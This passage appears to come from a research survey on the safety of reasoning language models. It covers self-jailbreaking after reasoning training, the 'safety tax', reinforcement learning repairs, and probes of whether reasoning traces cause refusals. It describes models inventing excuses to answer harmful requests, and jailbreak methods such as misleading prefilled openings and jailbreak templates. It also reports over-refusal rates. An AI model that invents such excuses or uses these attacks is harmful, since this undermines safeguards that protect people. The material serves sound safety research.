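In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied the opposite case, training that removes safety reasoning or never includes it. The models had learned to refuse harmful requests and then went through reasoning training on harmless subjects such as mathematics, science and code. They ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and included s1.1, several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning.

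Yong and Bach sent each model 313 plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT and had a judge grade only the final answers. The models' attack success rates rose from below 5% before reasoning training to between 60% and 95% afterward. Some other studies found lower rates after such training. In Zhao and colleagues' test, for example, s1.1-32B failed to refuse 50.6% of plain requests. One reason for the difference may be that Yong and Bach used a threshold of 2 on a harm scale from 1 to 5, which would count even mildly harmful answers.

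In many of the failures, the trace contained an excuse the user had never given. The model assumed, for example, that the user was a security professional, that the question was hypothetical, or that the answer was for research. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the excuses resemble those that attackers use. They used GPT-5 to find these passages and checked its results against 250 hand-labelled traces. It found 93% of the traces with self-jailbreaking, and 94% of the traces it flagged did contain it.

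The models usually still recognized that the requests were harmful. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its trace before excusing it. When asked only to classify the requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. A failure to understand the request therefore can't explain most of these answers. The training seems to have left the models' ability to recognize harmful requests intact but changed how they responded to them.

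Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. In the rest, the model complied without an excuse in its reasoning trace, so the excuses can't be the whole explanation. They may partly result from a stronger tendency to comply.

Measurements inside s1.1-7B support that view. Yong and Bach used contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to compliance, and another that corresponds to seeing a request as harmful. They then scored the activation at the end of a given sentence:

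score = (activation · direction at that layer) / length of all the layers' directions combined

A higher score means the activation points more strongly in that direction. At the end of the user's prompt, before the trace began, the compliance score was strongly negative for the original Qwen model and strongly positive for s1.1. In one trace that the researchers followed sentence by sentence, the excuses tended to raise the compliance score further and lower the harm score. When they pushed the activations back toward harm just after an excuse, the model could return to refusing. This intervention is better evidence of a cause than the scores alone, but it comes from one small model.

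The training data doesn't contain self-jailbreaking. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's 1,000 training examples for phrases typical of the excuses and found none. They also found self-jailbreaking in models whose only reasoning training was reinforcement learning. This fills a gap in the Olmo 3 evidence. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone barely changed the unsafe rate there, but the model tested had no refusals to lose.

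A small amount of safety reasoning prevented most of the damage. When Yong and Bach included 50 safety reasoning examples in s1.1-7B's training, roughly one for every 20 reasoning examples, the model refused more than 95% of requests on safety benchmarks and kept its reasoning performance. Fifty examples are probably too few to teach a model from scratch what to refuse, so reasoning training alone probably suppresses the model's original tendency to refuse rather than erasing it.

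### The safety tax

Repairing a reasoning model can make it worse at reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, named this cost, and *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as a difference in performance:

safety tax = reasoning performance before safety training − reasoning performance after it

If performance stays the same or improves, there is no tax.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three 32B reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples of two kinds. The first kind, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful question with the same short thought and an immediate refusal. The second comes from SafeChain, a set of long safety traces by Jiang and colleagues. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and then the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

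| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% / 60.4% | 35.4% / 0.8% | 51.5% / 30.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% / 50.7% | 40.4% / 6.3% | 54.5% / 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% / 29.5% | 34.8% / 1.2% | 41.4% / 30.5% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but also erased the gains from reasoning training. Afterward, none of the three models beat the standard Qwen model's 40.4% on GPQA. s1.1's average accuracy on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the standard model's 40.8%. Accuracy probably fell because the stock thought taught the models to stop thinking early on every kind of question.

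SafeChain reduced accuracy less, but it also improved safety less. It halved s1.1's rate of harmful answers, lowered the distilled model's by under 9 points, and did not lower LIMO's, though LIMO still lost 8 points of accuracy. The LIMO result suggests that the loss of accuracy isn't simply a consequence of making a model safer. Better training might therefore reduce it, although Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off between safety and accuracy as seemingly unavoidable.

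The DirectRefusal result also limits what can be claimed for safety reasoning, because it shows that a model can learn to refuse plain harmful questions from short refusals that contain no real reasoning. However, Huang and colleagues did not measure jailbreaks or over-refusal, and a model that had learned to refuse a lot would also have scored well on harmful questions.

### Reinforcement learning as a repair

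Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, tested whether reinforcement learning could make reasoning models safer without this loss. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning on three collections of safety traces: SafeChain, STAR-1 (about 1,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1), and traces from Reasoning-to-Defend, which trains a model on contrasting pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning. They also tested Reasoning-to-Defend's contrastive training itself.

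For reinforcement learning, the team used STAR-1's prompts but not its traces. The model wrote its own responses, and a reward model scored them. The table shows the share of AIR-Bench's harmful requests that each model refused (higher is safer) and its accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Safety training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: refused | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: AIME | Qwen3-8B: refused | Qwen3-8B: AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
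| None | 26% | 46.3% | 40% | 74.2% |
| SafeChain, supervised | 25% | 42.6% | 29% | 67.6% |
| Reasoning-to-Defend, supervised | 41% | 39.6% | 43% | 60.1% |
| Reasoning-to-Defend, contrastive | 41% | 41.7% | 55% | 68.3% |
| STAR-1, supervised | 59% | 46.9% | 51% | 74.7% |
| STAR-1 prompts, reinforcement learning | 66% | 49.5% | 58% | 75.2% |

Reinforcement learning gave the best result in every column, but the choice of data mattered more than the training method. For the distilled model, supervised training on STAR-1 more than doubled the refusal rate with no loss on AIME, while supervised training on SafeChain brought no improvement. For Qwen3-8B, SafeChain made the model clearly less safe. Adding traces about safety therefore does not always help, and poor traces can undo a model's existing safety training.

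The right data can also depend on the model. On AttaQ, a collection of adversarial questions scored from 0 to 1, supervised training on STAR-1 raised the distilled model's average score by 0.39 but raised that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues think STAR-1 suits the distilled model because both derive from DeepSeek-R1. They support this explanation with their finding that the distilled model already assigned higher probabilities to STAR-1's text than Granite did. Granite also had less to gain because it started from a higher score.

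The results weaken the idea of a fixed safety tax. Supervised training on STAR-1 lowered the distilled model's GPQA score by 1.7 points, a small fraction of the losses from DirectRefusal. Reinforcement learning lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points. The difference from Huang and colleagues' results may come partly from their learning rate, which was ten times as high and so changed their models more at each step.

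To see why reinforcement learning did less harm, Jia and colleagues measured how uncertain the distilled model was about its next token at words such as "wait" and "but", where a trace can change direction. They used entropy, which is zero when the model is sure of the next token:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

On harmful requests, average entropy fell from 0.24 to 0.12 after supervised training and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. On AIME problems, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 and 3.00 respectively. Reinforcement learning therefore reduced the model's uncertainty on harmful requests more than supervised training did, while preserving more of its exploration in mathematics. This fits the accuracy results but doesn't prove that exploration explains them.

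Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't use targeted attacks, so their study shows that reinforcement learning improves refusals but doesn't establish whether it improves jailbreak resistance. Neither AIR-Bench nor AttaQ can detect over-refusal. Other proposed fixes try to protect reasoning more directly. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter safety traces give a better trade-off, which suggests that DirectRefusal's problem wasn't only the length of its traces. *SAVeR²* combines supervised training on writing safety reasoning with reinforcement learning on moderately difficult prompts.

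### Harmful goals that the model must infer

Safety training usually shows a model requests whose harm is visible in the prompt. Fu and colleagues tested whether models trained this way also refuse when they have to piece together the harmful goal from scattered information. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and two versions of it with added safety training, one trained with STAR-1 and one with a method called SafePath.

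| Model | Unsafe, goal stated openly | Unsafe, goal inferred | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28% | 66% | 1.6% |
| With STAR-1 | 0% | 45% | 36.4% |
| With SafePath | 0% | 18% | 41.2% |

The SafePath and STAR-1 versions were both completely safe when the request appeared openly in the prompt. When the models had to infer the goal, the unsafe rate was 18% for SafePath and 45% for STAR-1. Partial help counted as safe, as in the team's tests of reasoning effort.

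Both repairs also made the model refuse more than a third of XSTest's harmless requests, up from almost none. Jia and colleagues applied the same STAR-1 data to the same model, so some of the gain they measured on harmful requests may have come from a general readiness to refuse. The 18% is also harder to interpret, since a model that refuses 41% of harmless requests would probably refuse some harmful ones without recognizing them as harmful.

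The weak point is probably that models learn to check the user's request for harm but not the conclusions they reach themselves. Difficulty piecing the information together doesn't seem to be the main problem. When Fu and colleagues built harmless versions of the same puzzles, GPT-OSS-20B worked out the goal at least 95% of the time.

Training can apparently also make a reasoning model safer when it has to infer the goal of a request. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-120B with deliberative alignment, and the model gave unsafe responses about 9% of the time when it had to infer the goal and the prompt contained no unrelated text. The rate was about 56% for Qwen3-Next-Thinking, the second-safest model in the survey of 32 models. Both models reason, and both refused every request that was stated openly. But they come from different developers, so the gap could have causes other than deliberative alignment.

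### Why the content of the reasoning matters

Mou and colleagues' results for three relatives of Qwen2.5-7B allow a more direct comparison between general reasoning and safety reasoning:

| Model | What it learned | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, automated search | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | To answer directly | 35.7% | 47.7% | 7.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | To reason in general | 52.9% | 84.2% | 3.3% |
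| Qwen2.5-7B with SaRO | To reason about safety | 12.3% | 10.7% | 4.1% |

The standard model did better than the distilled model but worse than the SaRO model, so reasoning traces don't seem to protect or harm a model by themselves. The content of the reasoning a model learned appears to matter more than whether it reasons at all.

The comparison is limited because DeepSeek started from a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics and used training data that contained far less about safety than SaRO's. On a second kind of automated search, the distilled model had the lowest ASR of the three, at 0.5%, compared with 9.3% for the SaRO model and 72.6% for the standard one. The distilled model was otherwise vulnerable, so its low rate may mean that the attack's prompts confused it.

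The SaRO model's advantage over the distilled one could also come partly from the refusals it learned alongside the traces. The answers-only experiment shows that the traces added something beyond the refusals, but not whether their safety content was responsible. Researchers could test this by training a third copy of the same base model on the same refusals, with traces of the same length that never assess whether the request is harmful.

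## What the reasoning trace does before a refusal

Training experiments compare whole models, but researchers can also test whether the self-reflection in a single trained model's trace changes its answer. When a trace mentions a safety rule and the model then refuses, the mention may have caused the refusal, or the model may have been going to refuse from the start and written a trace to match.

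In open models, the second explanation seems to fit most traces. A simple statistical model can usually predict the outcome before the trace begins, and most changes of direction in a trace don't change the answer. But traces can still affect the outcome. Inserting a few words in the first steps can turn compliance into refusal, and misleading openings that often jailbreak GPT-OSS when it answers directly are less effective when it thinks first.

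### Predicting the answer from the first token

The most detailed study is *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, by a team at Princeton University (June 2026). The team tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly from WildJailbreak, and 6,750 harmless ones. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labelled it as one.

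At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, from which it predicts the next token. The team recorded this list at the first token of the trace and trained a linear probe on it. A linear probe is a simple formula that weights the numbers and adds them up:

probability of refusal = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the representation, reduced to 100 dimensions, and the probe learns w and b from examples. The probe's scores come only from prompts it was not trained on.

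The probe predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe's yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, averaged over refusals and compliances. A probe given only the text of the first token did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at the end, just before the trace began.

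The team also measured how far apart refusals and compliances were at each point in the trace:

separation = (distance between the two groups' averages)² / variation within the groups

The separation was high at the first token, fell through the middle of the trace and rose again at the end. Five other models showed the same pattern, including Qwen3-32B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

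The probe's ability to predict the outcome doesn't necessarily mean that the outcome is settled before the model reasons. The probe may be detecting how dangerous the prompt looks, which would also affect any reasoning that follows. The comparison with the first token's text doesn't rule this out, because the opening word of a trace carries very little information about the prompt. A probe trained on the text of the whole prompt would have been a stronger control.

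The paper also cites earlier work in which poorly aligned reasoning models kept a strong internal signal for refusal through most of the trace and lost it just before answering. Both findings can be true if the late loss is predictable from the prompt.

### Whether later thinking changes the answer

To go beyond prediction, the Princeton team cut traces short. Each model wrote eight traces per prompt, and the team cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. The model then gave eight final answers from each cut. If a share q of the eight are refusals, their disagreement is

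4q(1 − q)

This measure is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly, and coin flips would average 0.875. After 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further when the trace was cut later. An average of 0.2 would result, for example, if one in five partial traces led to an even split and the rest to unanimous answers.

A short part of the trace is enough to make the answers consistent. This is weaker evidence that the rest of the trace has no effect, because the measure compares only answers produced after cutting the trace at the same point. A model that always complied after 20% of its trace and always refused after the full trace would score 0 at both points.

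GPT-OSS-20B gave fewer harmful answers when its reasoning trace was cut later, but it also refused more harmless requests. The other three models tended to comply more with both kinds of request when their traces were cut later. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little.

The team also compared thinking on with thinking off, using 32 answers per prompt in each mode. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Thinking therefore changed the outcome for up to 30% of prompts, though the team treats its effect as small. Thinking did not both improve safety and reduce over-refusal in any model, which fits the mixed results from other tests that switched thinking on and off.

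Self-reflection should be easiest to see where a trace changes direction. Three commercial language models labelled each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance, or neutral. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a reversal between refusal and compliance. For each reversal, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it and generated 100 answers from each point.

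| Model | Reversals per trace | Reversals per trace that changed the refusal rate significantly | Share of reversals with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

About three quarters of the reversals came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. When a reversal had an effect, it moved the answers in the expected direction 87% to 98% of the time. Self-reflection can therefore cause a refusal, but in these models it seldom does. GPT-OSS-20B reversed least often, but its reversals were the most likely to affect the answers.

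The test probably misses some real effects. With 100 answers on each side, a change from 50% to 60% refusals would usually not be statistically significant. The three labelling models gave the same label to only 64% of the text segments, and a reversal that exists only because of a labelling error will have no effect. A trace can also affect the answer without reversing, as when a model recalls a rule, applies it and refuses.

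These prompts also differ from the ones where reasoning helps most. Fu and colleagues found that more reasoning made GPT-OSS much safer when it had to infer the harmful aim from scattered clues. A model can't easily determine at the first token that it will refuse if it hasn't yet inferred the request's purpose.

### Noticing a risk and answering anyway

Mao and colleagues attach great importance to the later parts of the trace. They divided each trace into three stages: noticing a risk, analyzing it and choosing a response. Models had noticed the risk before giving nearly 80% of the harmful answers in their main analysis and 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's.

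Mao and colleagues call this self-jailbreak, a term that Yong and Bach used more narrowly for the excuses models invent after training on harmless reasoning tasks. Mao and colleagues sort the cases into three categories. In "warning", the model assumes that adding a disclaimer makes the answer acceptable. In "benign reframing", it decides that the user probably has an innocent purpose, such as study. In "logical fallacies", it reaches a mistaken conclusion because the prompt contains complicated or contradictory conditions.

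| Model | Warning | Benign reframing | Logical fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.0% | 40.9% | 2.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 58.5% | 39.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 36.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.2% | 38.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 36.9% | 4.2% |

The percentages cover only cases where the model noticed the risk. For R1, the warning category makes up about 53% of all harmful answers (0.937 × 57.0%). A language model sorted the cases, and its labels correlated well with those of two human experts (0.83 and 0.85). It disagreed with them mainly over whether a case was benign reframing or a logical fallacy.

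These frequencies don't establish that the override caused the harmful answer, because they only describe what the traces contain. Both this study and the Princeton one tested Qwen3-8B on WildJailbreak, and in the Princeton test only about 8% of that model's reversals changed the likely answer. In many of the cases Mao and colleagues counted, the model may already have been set to comply when it noted the risk. Yong and Bach's measurements of s1.1-7B fit this explanation, since that model leaned toward compliance before its trace began. Cutting the traces right after they mention the risk, and having the model answer from there, would help test the explanation. If most of those answers were refusals, that would mean the later steps caused the harmful answers.

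Mao and colleagues showed that training on different later reasoning steps changes the outcome. In one method, they kept the part of the trace that identifies the risk, rewrote the rest and trained the model on the result, which cut Qwen3-32B's attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 35.2% to 3.2%. In a second method, they left the flawed trace in place and added a self-check at the end. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 38.8% to 8.0% when they trained the model only on the self-check and the answer, and to 22.4% when they also trained it on the flawed reasoning.

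The second comparison suggests that imitating flawed reasoning is harmful even when a correction follows. Neither method isolates the effect of self-reflection, because the models also learned from safe answers. The training set was built on harmful requests, and the paper's benchmarks don't measure over-refusal, so some of the gain may come from the models becoming more likely to refuse requests in general.

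### Steering the first few steps

Inserting text into a trace is a more direct test, because the researcher controls what changes. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this with six open reasoning models that accept images as well as text. A separate safety model scored each reasoning step as the reasoning model wrote it. When the score fell below a threshold, the software rejected the step and inserted "Wait, think safely" before the reasoning model tried again.

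On one set of jailbreaks, the attack success rate of the reasoning model R1-Onevision fell from 69.1% to 5.7%. The model it was built from, before the reasoning training, had a rate of 19.1%. On another set, LlamaV-o1's rate fell from 63.3% to 5.7%.

Ghosal and colleagues then limited the software's interventions to the first few steps. In the three models they tested this way, most of the benefit came from the first one to three steps. They suggest that a model forms its plan early and then elaborates on it. This agrees with the Princeton finding that 20% of a trace is usually enough to make the answers consistent.

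The safety model's filtering can't explain all of the improvement. When it chose the best of up to 20 ordinary next steps, without the inserted phrase, the chosen step still scored below the threshold. With the phrase, two candidates could be enough to reach it. Phrases that mentioned safety worked, but phrases such as "Wait, think again" did little. Apparently, an instruction to reconsider works only if it includes what to consider.

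These results show that text early in a trace can cause a refusal, but not that a model's own self-reflection does, because the phrase was supplied to the models and they rarely produced a safe next step without it. Mou and colleagues' experiment with borrowed traces has the same limitation.

A safety reminder can also make a model refuse too often. The Princeton team tried a simpler method on its four models, starting every trace with a short sentence about thinking of safety first. The table shows the results with and without that sentence.

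| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% |

The sentence changed many outcomes, but it didn't make the models much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In all four models, it also reduced the number of reversals that affected the answer. Ghosal and colleagues' method may do less damage because it intervenes only when a step looks unsafe. They report that accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, barely changed (65.2% to 65.0%). This shows that the method preserves ordinary reasoning, but a mathematics test contains few requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones.

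### Recognizing intent across 19 models

Gao and colleagues compared 19 reasoning models to look for a link between traces and answers. GPT-4o split each trace into short segments and labelled each segment by its function. The team used these labels to calculate how often a model recognized the user's intent early and what share of its trace was directly harmful. They compared the models' averages using Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

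| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Recognizing intent and harmful content in the trace | −0.91 |
| Recognizing intent and risk level of the answer | −0.95 |
| Recognizing intent and absence of an explicit refusal | −0.93 |
| Harmful content in the trace and risk level of the answer | 0.92 |
| Harmful content in the trace and how usable the harmful answer is | 0.81 |

These correlations are very strong, and differences between developers don't explain them away, at least for intent and answer risk. The correlation between those two, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.93 among the eight Qwen3 models and −0.86 among the seven DeepSeek-R1 models.

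These correlations across models still don't show that recognizing intent makes a given model refuse. Each model contributes only one average to each measure, and a model with better safety training may both recognize intent and refuse more often. Greater size or general ability could have the same effect. Suppose model A recognizes harmful intent in 30% of its traces and gives unsafe answers 60% of the time, whether or not it has recognized the intent. Model B recognizes intent in 90% of its traces and gives unsafe answers 10% of the time, again regardless. Model B recognizes intent more often and is much safer, although recognition doesn't affect how either model answers.

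Mao and colleagues found that almost all of R1's harmful answers followed reasoning traces that mentioned a risk, so recognizing a risk didn't guarantee a refusal. To tell whether it helped, we would also need to know how often the traces before R1's safe answers mentioned one. Even a strong correlation within one model wouldn't prove that recognizing a risk leads to refusal, because blatantly harmful requests are easier both to recognize and to refuse.

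Part of the correlation may also come from the definitions. Gao and colleagues describe their measure of intent as recognizing harm early and steering the reasoning toward safety. A model that does both is already likely to answer safely.

### Unsafe behaviour from the starting model

If self-reflection often has no effect, a model's earlier training may decide many outcomes. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (April 2026) presents evidence for this in models that learned safety reasoning by distillation. The researchers, at the University of Maryland, trained six standard models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on safety traces from seven reasoning models, some of which were smaller than the models trained on their traces. The paper calls each standard model the "base" of its trained version, although the standard models had already been instruction-tuned.

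Training the models to reason about safety made them harder to jailbreak. For example, an automated jailbreak search succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 68% of requests before the training and 18% after it. But the trained models were often inconsistent when the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. Many prompts that produced an unsafe answer on the first try produced safe answers more than half the time.

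The researchers then compared each response's internal representation in the trained model with its representation in the starting model. The two representations tended to be more similar for unsafe responses. The researchers therefore chose the response with the least similar representations from each set of eight. This reduced the attack success rate by a relative average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark, and by 22% to 48% in models that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. It made almost no difference in models with ordinary instruction tuning.

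Choosing the response the model was most confident in made safety worse. The researchers conclude that unsafe answers come from habits already in the starting model that safety training didn't remove.

That is plausible, but an answer's similarity to the starting model's writing is weak evidence that it carried over from that model. The starting model rarely wrote the kind of policy analysis and refusals that safety training teaches, but it routinely wrote ordinary help, which unsafe answers resemble. Unsafe answers would therefore be more similar to its writing than refusals are, even if something else caused them, such as a mistake in the reasoning. The choice of response also lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by 11%, so it selects for something besides safety.

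The eight samples also show a limit of the early-decision account. All eight responses to a prompt start from the same representation of it, but for some prompts, only some of the responses are safe. In those cases, something the model writes after reading the request must determine whether the response is safe. The Princeton and steering results suggest that this usually happens early in the trace.

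### Recovering from a misleading opening

In the clearest example of self-reflection, a transcript from Li and colleagues' survey, GPT-OSS continued from a misleading opening, then referred to its policy and refused.

In one transcript, the model had the misleading text in its own trace and still refused, so opening a trace with such text doesn't always determine the answer. A single transcript can't show how often the model recovers, and the team may have picked this one because it was unusually clear. It also can't prove that the reflection caused the refusal, since nobody knows what the same run would have produced without it.

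The survey's rates are better evidence of how much thinking contributes. Under strong misleading openings on AdvBench, GPT-OSS-120B had an attack success rate of 0% with thinking on and 35.2% when the team forced it to answer directly. With 520 prompts, chance can't explain that difference. Another version of the paper gives slightly lower rates for direct answers.

However, the two conditions differ in where the misleading text appears as well as in how much the model reflects. The text opened the trace when thinking was on, so the model could still start its answer from scratch. With thinking off, it opened the answer, and the model had to contradict what appeared to be part of its own answer to the user.

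The recovery is also consistent with the model deciding to refuse before it starts thinking. GPT-OSS-120B refuses almost all AdvBench requests when they arrive without a misleading opening, so it probably leans toward refusal as soon as it has read the prompt. If so, the inserted text pushes it away from refusing, and the thinking returns it to its initial leaning rather than leading it to a new conclusion.

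## Does a larger model resist better?

GPT-OSS-120B has almost six times as many parameters as GPT-OSS-20B, but it ranked two places lower in the survey of 32 models. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their total is the usual measure of its size.

Model size is a poor guide to jailbreak resistance. Models with fewer than about 3 billion parameters are usually easy to attack. In some model families, resistance keeps improving up to 70 billion parameters, but in others it levels off or gets worse. Developers also change many other things between small and large models, and the available studies of reasoning models don't vary size alone.

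### Trends based on two sizes

In their survey, Li and colleagues found no consistent relation between model size and safety. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family but less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, R1-distilled and Llama families. They conclude that larger models tend to be more vulnerable in most open families.

Most of these trends rest on very few models. Seven of the 13 families were tested at only one size. Gemma (12B and 27B), GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) and Llama (8B and 70B) were tested at two, and any two models will show a rise or a fall unless they tie. If size had no effect and each of the five families were equally likely to trend up or down, a 4–1 or 5–0 split in either direction would occur 37.5% of the time.

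The R1-distilled family has five sizes, but DeepSeek built them from five different models, and only the largest started from one that had already been trained to refuse. In the Qwen3 family, whether the larger model resists better depends on the setting. On SORRY-Bench with no added text, the 32B model gave slightly fewer unsafe responses than the 8B model when thinking was off, but more when it was on. With strong prefilled text and thinking on, the 32B model did worse than the 8B model if unsafe reasoning traces count, but slightly better if only answers do.

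Young's multi-turn attack succeeded less often against the larger GPT-OSS model, the opposite of the survey's order. It succeeded on 78% of requests against the 20B model and 73% against the 120B model. With 100 requests each, chance could easily produce that difference, so the two models may be about equally resistant. Both are also mixture-of-experts models, and they differ much less in active parameters per token (3.6 billion and 5.1 billion) than in total size.

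### Safety scores for R1 and Qwen3

Gao and colleagues tested more sizes per family than the survey did. They combined ten measures into one score for each of their 19 reasoning models:

overall safety = (100 − risk exposure + safety awareness) / 2

| Model | Overall safety | Risk exposure (lower is safer) | Safety awareness (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 series, 1.5B | 33.8 | 65.4 | 32.9 |
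| R1 series, 7B | 38.5 | 61.1 | 38.0 |
| R1 series, 8B | 40.0 | 59.4 | 39.4 |
| R1 series, 14B | 42.0 | 58.0 | 41.9 |
| R1 series, 32B | 42.1 | 57.7 | 41.8 |
| R1 series, 70B | 42.3 | 55.8 | 40.4 |
| R1, 671B | 51.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 37.1 | 62.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.1 | 41.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.6 | 24.9 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6 | 26.5 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0 | 23.4 | 65.3 |
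| Qwen3-32B | 69.8 | 16.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4 | 13.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 54.0 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Risk exposure is the average of four measures: how much of the trace is harmful, how often the answer lacks an explicit refusal, how harmful the answer is, and how easily someone could carry it out. Safety awareness is the average of six measures. Three concern the trace: how much of it raises objections or turns to a safe alternative, how close that alternative is to the original request, and whether the model recognizes the user's intent early. The other three are the agreement between the risk in the trace and the risk in the answer, the length and density of the response, and "risk reduction", which is based on how far the answer lowers a safety classifier's estimate of danger.

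Some of these are odd measures of safety, because a longer response scores higher and a harmful answer can gain points for agreeing with a harmful trace. The composite itself may therefore create the pattern, a possibility worth checking.

Both halves of the score got much worse at 235B, so the large drop there isn't caused by the composite score. Compared with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share of answers without an explicit refusal rose from 29.5% to 79.6%, and the harm score for answers rose from 3.2 to 20.7 out of 100. The composite does cause the small dip between 14B and 32B. Risk exposure improved between those sizes, but the risk-reduction measure, which varies widely between neighbouring sizes, fell from 80.5 to 36.6. Without the risk-reduction measure, the overall scores would be about 69.5 at 14B, 71.8 at 32B and 56.6 at 235B.

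Gao and colleagues attribute the drop at 235B to an "always-help" tendency that appears once a model passes some level of capability. The R1 series is evidence against a general threshold, since its largest model is also its safest. Qwen3-235B-A22B also uses only about 22 billion parameters per token, while the 32B model uses all of its parameters, so the 235B model isn't the largest Qwen3 model by active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion, but it has the highest score in the table. Ordered by active parameters, the Qwen3 scores are 37, 54, 76, 65, 67, 71, 54 and 70, which no longer looks like a rise followed by a fall.

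Size is also only one possible reason for the improvement in the R1 series. More than half of the gain from 1.5B to 671B comes in the last step, from a distilled model to R1 itself, and only R1 had a training stage that rewarded safety. The tenfold increase in size from 7B to 70B added less than 4 points.

### Large and small siblings

Older work on standard models didn't settle the question. Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were somewhat harder to attack, but they compared only three sizes. In 2024, HarmBench found no link between size and robustness within model families ranging from 7B to 70B parameters.

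In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled test. They used Pythia, a family of ten models that share an architecture and training data, and turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. They then added text to each input to try to make the classifier change a correct label. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on a word-length task, model size made no difference. These models had no safety training, and size alone didn't reliably protect them.

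The result was different for models that had learned to refuse. Howe and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 Instruct models from 0.5B to 14B with StrongREJECT requests, and each larger model resisted better than the last. They counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack. The smallest model had refused only about 56% of the full set, presumably the most obviously harmful requests, so this method of counting probably made it look safer than it was.

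The researchers think larger models did better because they learn more from each safety example. In a separate experiment, they retrained classifiers on successful attacks. The larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of retraining but more computing power to reach the same resistance. They also resisted attacks better when the attacker's text moved from the very end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, but no model resisted reliably when the text moved to the beginning. If the researchers' explanation is right, size makes safety training more effective but doesn't replace it.

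Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, also tested the Qwen2.5 family, this time up to 72B, and found that ASR fell steeply with size. Pal sent 400 plain harmful requests to each of 12 models, then sent the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. The Qwen2.5 and Llama models below are all standard models. "Unclear replies" are replies to jailbreaks in which the model neither clearly refused nor clearly complied.

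| Model | ASR, plain | ASR, jailbreak | Unclear replies | Jailbreak ASR minus unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
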